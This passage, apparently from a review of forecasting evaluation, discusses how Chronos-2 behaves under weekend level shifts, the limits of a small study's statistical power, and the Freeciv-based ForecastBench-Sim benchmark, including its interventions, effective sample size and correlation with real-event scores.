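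This argument applies only once the recent observations come from the new regime. Just after a level shift, they still come from the old one, and the error grows with the size of the shift, as it does for Unchanged. The weekend results fit this explanation. Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but by only 2% on Sundays. Its input covered a little over five days, so it contained mostly weekdays at the start of Saturday but a full Saturday by Sunday.

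This study uses real data, which is an advantage over simulations, and its repeated weekends provide many examples of the same change. But weekends and off-peak hours recur on a known timetable, unlike most regime shifts. The study also has only nine comparisons, so a rank correlation would have to be about 0.7 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The study therefore does not rule out a moderate relationship.

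### Separate simulated histories

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) goes further and simulates whole histories. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technologies and fight. Forecasters receive a report on the game at turn 60 and predict outcomes between turns 90 and 270, such as the size of a civilisation's treasury. The game then continues, which reveals the actual outcomes.

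The evaluators can also copy a saved game, change one thing and continue both versions. In two pilots, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. The two versions show the outcome with and without the intervention, as in SynForecast, but the effects come from interactions within the game instead of a fixed shift. Simulation also produces many disruptions quickly. In a related analysis of treasury forecasts, about half of the outcomes 180 to 210 turns ahead fell below a model's 10% quantile, so its intervals greatly understated the risk of a collapse.

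The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no forecasting questions but only 11 game worlds, so the number of questions can be misleading. If the questions within each world had a correlation of 0.3 and the worlds were independent, the full set would contain about as much information as 36 independent questions. Lee and colleagues propose continuing each game many times with different random numbers, which would show how likely each outcome was, not just what happened once. That would reduce the noise in each answer, but testing forecasters in more varied situations would still require more worlds.

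Performance in the game is also only partly related to performance on real events. Across 30 AI models, scores on this benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench, which uses questions about real events. The game has fixed rules and computer-controlled players that follow simple strategies, whereas people and governments often respond to a real shift in ways that change its course.
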